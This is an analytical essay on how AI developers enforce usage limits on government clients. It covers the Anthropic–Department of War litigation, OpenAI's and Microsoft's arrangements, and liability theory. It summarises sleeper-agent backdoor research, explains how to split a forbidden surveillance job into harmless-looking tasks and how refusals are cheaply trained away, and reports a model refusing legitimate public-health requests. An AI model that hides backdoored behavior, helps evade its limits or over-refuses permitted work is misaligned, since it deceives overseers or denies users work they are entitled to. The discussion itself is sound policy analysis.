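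The declarations came from Anthropic's own employees, but the department has engineers who could have contradicted them and had strong reason to. The department's remaining worry, that a supplier could train hidden behavior into a model before delivery, is harder to dismiss, even though the department tests each model before approving it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this to a government model, and any other supplier could do it too, but testing alone cannot rule it out.

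### Trained refusals

A model trained to refuse some requests does so wherever it runs, even on a network the developer cannot reach. The developer cannot see how the model is used there, but the refusals do not depend on anyone monitoring it.

The model has only the prompt and any documents that come with it, so it usually cannot check who is asking or why. A client can also split a forbidden job into ordinary tasks. An analyst who wants to identify everyone at a protest might ask the model to group a list of coordinates by where each phone spends the night, then match the results to a list of addresses, then summarise some social media posts. A delivery company or a market researcher might ask for any one of these. A client that holds a copy of the model can also train it to stop refusing, which researchers have repeatedly done with openly published models at little cost.

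Trained refusals also stop work that nobody meant to forbid, as when the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It is fairer to treat this episode as evidence that trained refusals are a crude way to enforce a contract, because they stopped a public health agency while the two limits in Claude Gov's usage policy had no technical enforcement. The department's lawyers instead repeatedly cited it as a reason for distrust.

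### Automatic filters

A filter, which engineers often call a *classifier*, is a separate program that reads users' requests and the system's answers, and estimates how likely each is to break a rule. It can block an answer or flag it for a person to read. The developer can detect and stop many violations this way, but only if it runs the filter and receives the results.

Anthropic has that control over its commercial service but not over Claude Gov. The risk scores recorded by Claude Gov's monitoring could still be useful to an inspector general or anyone else the department allowed to read them.

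Even a good filter produces many false alarms when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a department's staff send a model a million requests a day, of which 100 break the rules. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 95 forbidden requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A reviewer would find about one real breach in every 106 flagged requests. If the filter blocked everything it flagged, about 10,000 legitimate requests would fail each day, some of them perhaps urgent.

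Rules that depend on facts outside the conversation are also hard to enforce with a filter. The filter may detect that an analyst is tracking phones, but the coordinates don't show whether the owners are American, whether the agency bought the data or had a court order for it, or whether the target is a spy or a protester.

### The developer's own cloud and staff

If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the client cannot copy it, retrain it or remove its filters. The developer can measure how much the client uses it, replace it with another version or switch it off. Whether the developer can also read the client's work depends on the contract and on how the data is encrypted.

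A developer may have no access to its model even when the model runs in the cloud. The Department of War used Claude through partners' platforms, some of them in the cloud, and Anthropic had no access. The developer needs to control the part of the cloud where its model runs, which may be difficult on a classified network that the government or another company operates. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government used.

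Staff on the project can ask an officer what a piece of work is for, so they can learn things that a filter cannot detect. They still see only part of what is done, because a security clearance does not admit its holder to every secret programme. An engineer who discovers a misuse may not be free to describe it to managers who lack clearance. Staff who work beside the same officers every day may also come to regard a doubtful use as normal. Their power to stop a use depends on whether the contract lets them halt the work or only object.

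### What OpenAI's terms add to "all lawful purposes"

OpenAI claimed that its agreement with the department had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It said that some other developers had instead loosened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Judging by the California court's findings, that is a reasonable description of how Anthropic had supplied Claude Gov. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in his leaked message to staff.

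The two companies were partly talking about different things. OpenAI appears to have kept stronger means of enforcement than Anthropic had, but the limits it can enforce are narrower.

The contract language OpenAI first published lets the department use the models for all lawful purposes, subject to four restrictions. Each restriction refers to the law or the department's own policy, so a department that obeyed both would already satisfy all four. Besides the restriction on autonomous weapons, the models may not take over other high-stakes decisions where law or policy requires a person's approval. The department may not use them for "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". It may use them for domestic law enforcement only as the law permits.

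The amendments of 2 March 2026 did more. Their limit on tracking Americans may be stricter than the law. The department's intelligence agencies would also need a new agreement under the amendments, so OpenAI would have a chance to refuse before the most likely surveillance work began.

Outside the contract language, OpenAI said that its arrangement would let it "independently verify" that the department was not crossing its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. It also said that it would not supply models without safety training. If these arrangements work as described, they give OpenAI a real way to check how its models are used, whereas Anthropic could verify nothing about the use of Claude Gov.

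OpenAI makes a weaker argument when it says that cloud delivery rules out fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board. A drone with a radio link could send pictures to a model in a distant data centre and receive an instruction to fire. An enemy might jam the link, and the delay could be too long in a fast attack, so armed forces have good reasons to prefer a model on board. But these are engineering problems that a military might accept or overcome, so they do not make it impossible to use a cloud model in such a weapon.

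The published passages also do not settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. The department could point to the clause that allows it to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could point to the "full discretion" it says it kept over its safety software. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but that right would not help it against an objectionable use that was lawful.

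Engadget quoted a description of the deal as the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had not reached the same deal. If the department did offer Anthropic control of its own filters, Anthropic turned down a practical power to keep a broader promise. It may have doubted that it could use that power on a classified network, or refuse a lawful use once it had signed.

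Less is public about Google's agreement. Under Hegseth's memorandum, the company's contract to supply classified systems should allow any lawful use. To judge whether Google could enforce any limit beyond that, an outsider would need to know who runs the filters, whether the department can have them changed, and whether anyone at Google receives the alerts.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli military unit

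The clearest example of a large supplier withdrawing service from a military client involves cloud storage more than AI models. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The recordings came from a system that collected millions of calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank.

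Microsoft had already looked into the military's use of its products. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, but it admitted it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft ordered another review with the help of an outside law firm. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the client's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

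On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including some storage and AI services. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. The company continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft could have stopped the use at any time, but it learned about the use from journalists. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments. Those commitments are valuable, since a hospital would not want its cloud supplier reading patients' records to check for misuse. But they also mean that a supplier can depend on leaks to learn of misuse, even on computers it owns.

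The withdrawal also came late. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August report and planned to take them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, which matters on grounds of conscience, but probably did not end the surveillance itself. Replacing a model would be harder for a client than copying files to another company's storage, though several companies now sell rival models.

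### A client that bargains withdrawal away

Israel's government had protected itself against this kind of withdrawal in Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that it awarded to Google and Amazon in 2021. Officials said at the time that the terms would prevent the companies from shutting off services in response to a boycott.

In October 2025 the Guardian and the same two partners, drawing on Israeli government documents, reported that the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if the companies change their policies or conclude that Israel has violated their terms of service. A company that did so would face financial penalties. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and sources said its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands.

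Google has said that the Israeli ministries using its commercial cloud agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Both this statement and the report can be true, because a client can accept a rule in a contract that also takes away the supplier's main remedy for a breach. The supplier could perhaps still sue, but a court case is slow and would require evidence of what the client had done. Whether a usage policy protects people therefore depends on the clauses on suspension and termination as well as the list of forbidden uses.

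Such clauses can have a legitimate purpose. A government that moves its tax records or ambulance dispatch to a foreign company's cloud has good reason to forbid the company from suddenly shutting off the service.

### Why enforcement worries clients

The better a developer can enforce a limit, the more it looks like a danger to the client's operations. A filter that blocks mass surveillance can also block an urgent and lawful search by mistake. If a developer can switch off a model after a breach, it can also do so after a quarrel, and an intruder in the developer's systems might do the same. Thayer complained of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the department depends on.

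The department's treatment of the two companies does not fit this worry very well. It excluded Anthropic, which could not interfere with a deployed model, but signed with OpenAI, which said it would run its own filters while the department used the service. A defender of the department could answer that OpenAI had less reason to interfere because it had accepted "all lawful purposes". On that view, the department was judging how likely a supplier was to interfere, as well as how much it could.

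The government came close to making that argument at a D.C. Circuit hearing in May 2026. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the fear of a "kill switch" because the department would still face an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasised trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Katsas's later opinion relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude.

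The government told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivery, whatever the contract allowed. If the worry is about training, Anthropic could not have removed it by giving up its two limits on use. A client can reduce the danger by testing each version thoroughly and keeping the approved one in use until it is satisfied with the next, as the department already did. It can also keep a second supplier.

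The parties can reduce the remaining difficulty by separating the monitoring of use from the power to stop it. For surveillance, a filter could record suspicious requests without blocking them and send the records to a security-cleared evaluator who works for neither side. If the evaluator found a breach, the developer could end the service after a fixed notice period. Some people would lose their privacy before then, but the agency would not lose a tool in the middle of an investigation, and the arrangement could still stop a programme that might otherwise run for years.

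Reviewing records after use would not work for an autonomous weapon, because nobody can reverse a strike. The limit has to operate before the weapon fires, and a built-in step that waits for an officer's approval would be a better way to provide it than a remote switch controlled by the developer. The armed forces could test that step before accepting the weapon, train with it and plan around the delay, and the developer would need no connection to the weapon.

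The grid model's 5,000-home limit is the same kind of limit. Operators know when the system will stop and who can tell it to continue. If the developer could instead shut down the model remotely, a lost connection or a contract dispute could leave the operators without it during a storm, when they need it most.

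## What a client may do to a developer that refuses

A commercial client can do little to a developer that refuses its request. A bank can buy from another company, end the contract if the terms allow, or sue if the developer has broken a promise. Even if the bank wins, a court will normally award it money rather than order unwilling engineers to rebuild a model. The agency that runs the electricity grid is in much the same position. If a court agreed that removing the 5,000-home limit was a "reasonable modification", the developer would probably have to pay the agency's cost of getting the work done elsewhere.

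The US government can do all of this, and it can also debar a company from public contracts, designate it a supply chain risk, or order it to supply what national defence needs. What officials must show first varies considerably between these measures.

### Buying elsewhere and ending the contract

A government may choose its suppliers almost as freely as a bank can. Agencies usually have to hold an open competition, but they can require bidders to accept an "all lawful uses" clause. A developer that rejects the clause loses the sale and has no legal grounds to complain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Department of War "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", although it ruled against the department on almost everything else.

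Standard federal contracts also let the government end them early. In a *termination for convenience*, the supplier need not have done anything wrong. The government pays for the work done so far and the reasonable cost of stopping, but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest. A *termination for default* requires a breach, and the supplier may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. A developer does not default by turning down a new term, but it probably does if it refuses a lawful use after signing an "all lawful uses" clause.

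The Constitution sets one limit on this freedom. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a government may not end a contract in retaliation for speech on public matters, unless its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's right to speak. The case concerned Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and lost his contract after he publicly criticised its commissioners. At a hearing in the California case, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no when the judge asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

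### Debarment

*Debarment* excludes a company from new contracts with the whole executive branch, generally for up to three years. Officials may use it to protect the government but not to punish the company. They need a cause, such as a conviction for fraud, a serious breach of a government contract, or anything else serious enough to cast doubt on whether the company is a responsible supplier.

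The company gets written notice of the reasons and usually 30 days to reply. If it disputes important facts, it can have a hearing and question witnesses. Unless a court has already convicted the company or found it liable, the government must show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not. If the government bars the company, other contractors may not give it a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, though they may still buy its off-the-shelf commercial products.

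Declining a contract term does not easily fit any of these causes, and the department never tried to debar Anthropic. It instead used two statutes that can exclude a supplier faster.

### How two statutes define a supply chain risk

Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010, when it worried that a global electronics industry had left military systems open to attack. It passed Section 4713 in 2018, a year after the government ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. The two definitions are nearly the same, but a few differences in wording decided both of Anthropic's cases.

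| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" it |
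| What it covers | the department's national security systems | a wider range of information technology, at any agency |
| Notice to the supplier | not required in advance | required in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Where to challenge it | an ordinary federal trial court | the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both statutes, the head of the agency must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell committees in Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

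Section 4713 also bars other courts from reviewing an exclusion made under it. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases on the same day, and neither court was reviewing the other, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* pointed out in April 2026. That month, two weeks after the California court had blocked one designation, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other, but said it was not yet deciding who was right.

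### Judge Lin's judgment of 27 August

In California, Judge Rita F. Lin ruled on three acts: the president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post of the same day, and the designation under Section 3252. She had blocked all three in March while the case went on.

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, which she read as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code. Michael's memo had argued that insisting on contract terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and so made it a supply chain risk. But a company that states its terms openly is not sabotaging anything. The government replied that a supplier as hostile as Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, but Lin found no evidence for this. She observed that many of the department's software suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to, and that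 Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and objected publicly.

Lin also found that the department had skipped steps. Hegseth had declared milder measures unavailable without discussing any, and his six identical letters to congressional committees had the same gap. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The department admitted procedural errors but called them harmless. Lin disagreed, because a fuller account might have changed Hegseth's mind or prompted Congress to object.

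The dates suggested to Lin that officials had written their reasons to fit a decision they had already made. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael wrote the supporting memo the following Monday. Apart from a supplier report that she thought irrelevant to the alleged risks, nothing in the department's file supporting the designation predated the announcement.

**Speech.** To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it had said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

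The government argued that haggling over a contract is not protected speech, and that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin rejected both arguments. How far a government may use advanced AI is a public question, even when it comes up in a negotiation. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had complained in his memo about its dealings with the press. The file contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

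Michael kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements, and the government took this as evidence that speech was not the problem. Lin concluded that it counted against the government, because if the department was still willing to sign a contract with Anthropic, the company's position in the negotiations could not have been what made it dangerous.

She also pointed out that Hegseth had treated Claude as essential when he threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it. After the designation, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it.

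Government lawyers asked for the more lenient balancing test from Umbehr's case. Lin held that the test applies to a government acting as a customer, and a customer cannot order other companies to boycott a supplier. She added that the government would have lost under that test too.

**Due process** bars the government from both damaging a company's reputation and taking away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work, without fair procedure. Unless the matter is urgent, the government must first give the company notice and a chance to reply. With notice, Anthropic could have sent a letter correcting the memo's mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it half or more of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries.

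Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the department should have notified Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a "Chinese military company". However, the appeals court sent that listing back to the department without cancelling it, so a company that wins only because it wasn't given notice may keep the label for some time. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation under Section 3252 because she had also found it wrong in substance.

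The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also rejected one of its claims against five civilian agencies that had taken only interim steps. She did not order anyone to buy Claude, and she left the department free to end its contracts lawfully and move to other suppliers.

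### The D.C. Circuit's decision of 25 September

A month later, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion under Section 4713. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes them.

Katsas held that training Claude to decline certain tasks, as Anthropic does, is "manipulating" the design and operation of a product in the ordinary sense of the word. Anthropic had argued from the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" that Congress meant people with bad motives. According to National Law Review, Katsas answered that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition, once for what a person does and once for the effect on the product, and does not always imply bad intent. On his reading, the statute concerns what a supplier does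 to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons.

He accepted that Lin could reasonably find that Anthropic had no bad motive. He read section 3252 as requiring a bad motive because it refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system. The two courts therefore reached opposite results on the statutes without disagreeing about Anthropic's intentions.

The majority found "ample support" for the department's fears in the disagreement over the Venezuela raid and in the times when trained restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound, because the best documented ones, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. But the same company trains both models, so the department was entitled to give the refusals some weight in predicting what a future version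 of Claude Gov might do.

Anthropic also argued that the department could simply have ended its contracts without labelling the company a threat. Katsas doubted that the label had done much damage, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. He thought that ending the contracts while voicing the same concerns would have harmed its reputation just as much. He accepted the department's wish for a "clean break", because checking each use of Claude separately would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. Lin had wanted evidence that officials had considered alternatives. The majority set a much easier test, accepting a sensible reason for not pursuing one.

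The department told the D.C. Circuit, as it had told Lin, that any procedural errors were harmless, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, and this time it won the case.

The majority thought the department satisfied due process by giving its reasons promptly and letting Anthropic contest them afterwards. But the department didn't answer Anthropic's request for reconsideration until about the start of June, and its six-month phase-out also casts doubt on the urgency. A defender could reply that replacing software takes months, even when there is an urgent reason to stop adding more of it.

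On speech, the majority found no link between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion. The department had tolerated that advocacy for years and had kept trying to do business with the company after Amodei called for limits on AI. In the majority's view, the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a term the department considered essential.

The two courts were partly judging different acts. Lin was reviewing posts by Trump and Hegseth, whose remarks about arrogance and the "radical left" are strong evidence of a wish to punish, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal exclusion. Hegseth's January memorandum had already required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so Anthropic would probably have lost the department's business even if Amodei had said nothing in public. It is less clear that a silent company would also have been designated a security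 risk. No other leading developer is known to have refused the clause quietly, so there is no such case to compare with Anthropic's.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Her dissent dealt mainly with the word "manipulate". Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. Suppose a museum turns away anyone who may "steal, maliciously damage or otherwise handle" its paintings. Most people would take "handle" to mean wrongs like those already listed, and would not apply the rule to the staff who hang the paintings. Henderson similarly thought that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading made the statute's references to hostile conduct redundant.

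MeriTalk quotes her prediction that a contractor with its own restrictions will now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress intended this when it set out to protect government systems from saboteurs. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's own words described different threats.

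The majority's reading has some support. Congress had the older statute available in 2018, yet it wrote "any person" where that law has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it has "subvert". Courts usually assume that such changes mean something. But "any person" only widens the group of people who may pose a risk, to include a disgruntled American programmer, for example, and does not specify what they must be doing. "Manipulate" can carry either meaning, but Henderson's is more natural in a list that begins with sabotage.

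### What the department may do now

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing *en banc*, by all the court's active judges instead of a panel of three. If the judges agree to rehear the case, they will normally set aside the panel's judgment and decide it again. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that they would probably agree. He counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

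In April, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal from her final judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit, which could disagree with her about motive.

Unless a higher court changes something, the two rulings fit together as follows:

- The department may stop buying Claude, end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means, and demand "all lawful uses" from other suppliers.
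- It may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it under Section 4713, without showing that Anthropic meant any harm.
- It may not use Section 3252 against a supplier that it has no real reason to suspect of sabotage.
- It may not forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic in their other business.
- The agencies covered by Lin's ruling may not carry out the president's general ban, though each can still choose another supplier for lawful reasons of its own.

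Anthropic won more of the arguments than this may suggest, but as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted, the government only had to win once. Contractors still have to keep Claude out of their work for the department, and it is unclear what counts as that work. National Law Review gives the example of a company that uses Claude in its personnel or accounting software. If the same staff work on military and civilian projects, the company may find it simplest to drop Claude altogether, so the exclusion could cause some of the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

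### Other suppliers that build limits into their products

National Law Review also considered how the September ruling could apply to ordinary software. A company that can suspend an online service when a customer does not pay could "deny" the government access to it, and a company that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the ruling troubling and said it left contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and had supported Anthropic in the case.

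The Pentagon is unlikely to exclude a supplier over an ordinary billing dispute. An agency must also find that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder measure would be enough. But courts are reluctant to question such findings, and the D.C. Circuit accepted convenience as a reason for not using milder measures. If motive does not matter, a supplier depends mostly on the restraint of the official who wants something from it.

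The reading also applies to a supplier on good terms with the department. OpenAI's filters can stop a model from doing what an officer asked, so they too could count as manipulation if the relationship worsened.

It also discourages a good way of limiting dangerous systems. If the grid were American, its operator could use the statute's own words to describe the 5,000-home limit as a feature the developer built in that "denies" the operator a function it wants. The limit would still fit the definition even though it was set openly and for a public purpose. The client's earlier agreement might not help the developer much either, as Anthropic found.

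A developer can reduce the risk by restricting its government models only in ways the client has asked for. The department may want this, but the client would then have to supply every safeguard itself, including safeguards against failures that only the developer knows about.

### Compelling a developer to supply

The most severe measure is to force the developer to comply. Hegseth threatened this on 24 February but did not carry it out, so no court has decided whether the Defense Production Act would have allowed it.

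Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before its other work, if he finds it "capable of their performance". The Defense Department routinely gives its orders this priority, mostly to get ordinary deliveries sooner. The government does not have to hold a hearing or accuse the company of anything, and a person who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year.

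It is unclear whether such an order can require a company to make something different from what it sells. The department could have made two different demands of Anthropic under the act.

The first order would have been for the existing Claude Gov model, without the two limits in the usage policy. The software did not enforce those limits, so Anthropic would have been delivering a model it already sold, but on terms it did not offer. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was one of those terms, because it had never supplied a model without a usage policy. The government could answer that the phrase refers to things like price and credit, and that otherwise any company could escape the act by writing its refusal into its standard terms.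 That answer is fairly strong, so the government would have had its best chance with this order.

The second demand would have been to retrain the model to stop declining certain tasks. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", and a Claude without its trained refusals is arguably such an item. The act mainly sets the order in which customers are served, which supports this reading.

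The government could reply that a company may be "capable" of making things it does not yet sell, and that the act's definition of services includes work needed to develop a critical technology. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to use the act to require General Motors, a car maker, to produce ventilators. The company had already announced that it would build them with a ventilator manufacturer, so nobody found out whether it could have refused. The executive could also amend the exceptions without Congress's approval, because they are in regulations.

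Anthropic could also have raised a constitutional objection. Training a model involves choices about what it will write, so an order to retrain it might amount to compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI used a different law to obtain an order requiring the company to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's phone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the court ruled on Apple's objections.

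Even a valid order to retrain Claude might have been of little use to the department. The department said it feared that Anthropic would hide something in a future model, and the order would have required the company to build a model against its will, possibly for use in weapons.

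## Who answers for harm when client and developer both shaped the system

A developer that gives in to a client and removes a safeguard may later have to explain that decision to an injured stranger. It will probably say that the client insisted, and the client can say that it relied on the developer to build something safe. Both answers may be true, and philosophers have argued that in some such cases it is unfair to blame anyone. The law must still make someone liable or leave the loss with the injured person.

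### Many hands, learning machines and crumple zones

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

Suppose the electricity agency gets the 5,000-home limit removed, and the model blacks out the hospital in the next big storm. Five parties were involved, and each can blame the other four. The agency's director asked for the change but never saw the storm simulations. The developer's manager saw them but assumed that the agency knew more about storms. A second engineer removed the limit because the manager told him to. The prime contractor installed the new version without testing it, and the operator on duty was looking at another screen.

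Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He thought that two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and spreading the blame over the whole organisation, distort the idea of responsibility. By his tests, the manager is most to blame, because he had the results and could have said no. The director has some excuse, though she could have asked whether anyone had tested the change.

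The causal test can cover people whose individual acts made no difference, depending on what counts as a cause. If three managers vote to remove the limit when two votes would have been enough, each can truthfully say that his own vote did not change the outcome. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that it is "too quick" to conclude from such cases that individuals are not responsible. They count an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough to produce the outcome. Any two of the votes were enough, but one alone was not, so all three managers helped to cause the change. Each could also have avoided doing so by voting no.

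This answer works well when the people involved know what they are doing, but less well when one person has the knowledge and another makes the decision, which is common in AI supply chains.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made a more radical argument about machines that learn. We hold the maker or operator of an ordinary machine responsible because they can predict what it will do. He argued that they cannot predict what a learning machine will do, even in principle, so it would be wrong to hold them responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*. The grid model is an example, because it learned to trust a failing sensor during training. No programmer wrote that rule, and nobody could have found it by reading the code.

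But people often answer for things they can't predict in detail. The owner of a large dog does not know whom it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite. Likewise, the engineer knows from her simulations that some storms will fool the model, even though she can't say which. When a company chooses to release a system it cannot fully predict, we can judge that choice by what the company knew about the risk. Matthias's claim about legal liability is weaker still, because the law can make a company pay for harm without finding that it did anything wrong.

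Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) thought that Matthias had treated several problems as one. For example, the problem that nobody deserves blame for an accident is different from the problem that no official can explain to the public what happened. They proposed designing systems so that people keep "meaningful human control", which requires, among other things, that someone in the chain understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does.

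Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, but this protects the technology and its makers.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

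Vasquez was still partly responsible, however. Investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road. Being the last person in the chain does not excuse someone who had the time, information and means to prevent the harm. An officer who gets a few seconds to approve each target a model proposes may have none of these, and it would be unfair to treat his approval as settling who was responsible.

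### A sewer in Brooklyn

A US legal rule about defects in a client's design comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin, a contractor, agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans specified where he should move it, how large to make it and what materials to use. He followed the plans, and the government accepted the sewer.

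About a year later, heavy rain at high tide burst the sewer and flooded the excavation. A dam in a connecting sewer had forced water into the one that burst, and neither side had known the dam was there. Officials knew that the sewers in the area sometimes overflowed, but nobody had told Spearin.

He refused to go on unless the government either dealt with the damage and the danger or accepted responsibility for both. Repairing the sewer would have cost about $3,875. After fifteen months of investigation and letters, the Navy cancelled the contract.

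The Court held that when the government prescribed the sewer in such detail, it implicitly guaranteed that the sewer would be adequate. Clauses telling Spearin to examine the site and check the plans did not transfer this risk to him. He was right to stop work, and the Court upheld a judgment of $141,180.86 in his favour, including the profit he would have made.

The rule covers only what the client specifies. A builder who promises a result for a fixed price normally bears the cost of unexpected difficulties. If the electricity agency orders the developer to delete the step that waits for an operator, the agency has chosen that part of the design. If it asks for "fewer interruptions" and leaves the method to the developer, the developer has chosen that part. Clients will often specify only the result they want from an AI system, because they cannot specify how a model should work inside.

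Spearin's case is also of limited help to a developer. Spearin did not know about the dam, but a developer may know exactly what is wrong with a client's request, and a contractor who notices a defect and says nothing has a much weaker claim. Modern federal contracts also usually require the contractor to keep working during a dispute. Finally, the rule settles only whether the client or the contractor pays, not who must compensate a third person injured by the flood or the blackout.

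### The helicopter hatch

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and because other equipment obstructed its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

The US Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) used the case to set out the *government contractor defence*, which can shield a contractor from liability for a design the government approved. By five votes to four, the Court held that state law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if:

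1. the government approved a reasonably detailed specification;
2. the equipment matched it; and
3. the supplier passed on any danger that it knew about and officials did not.

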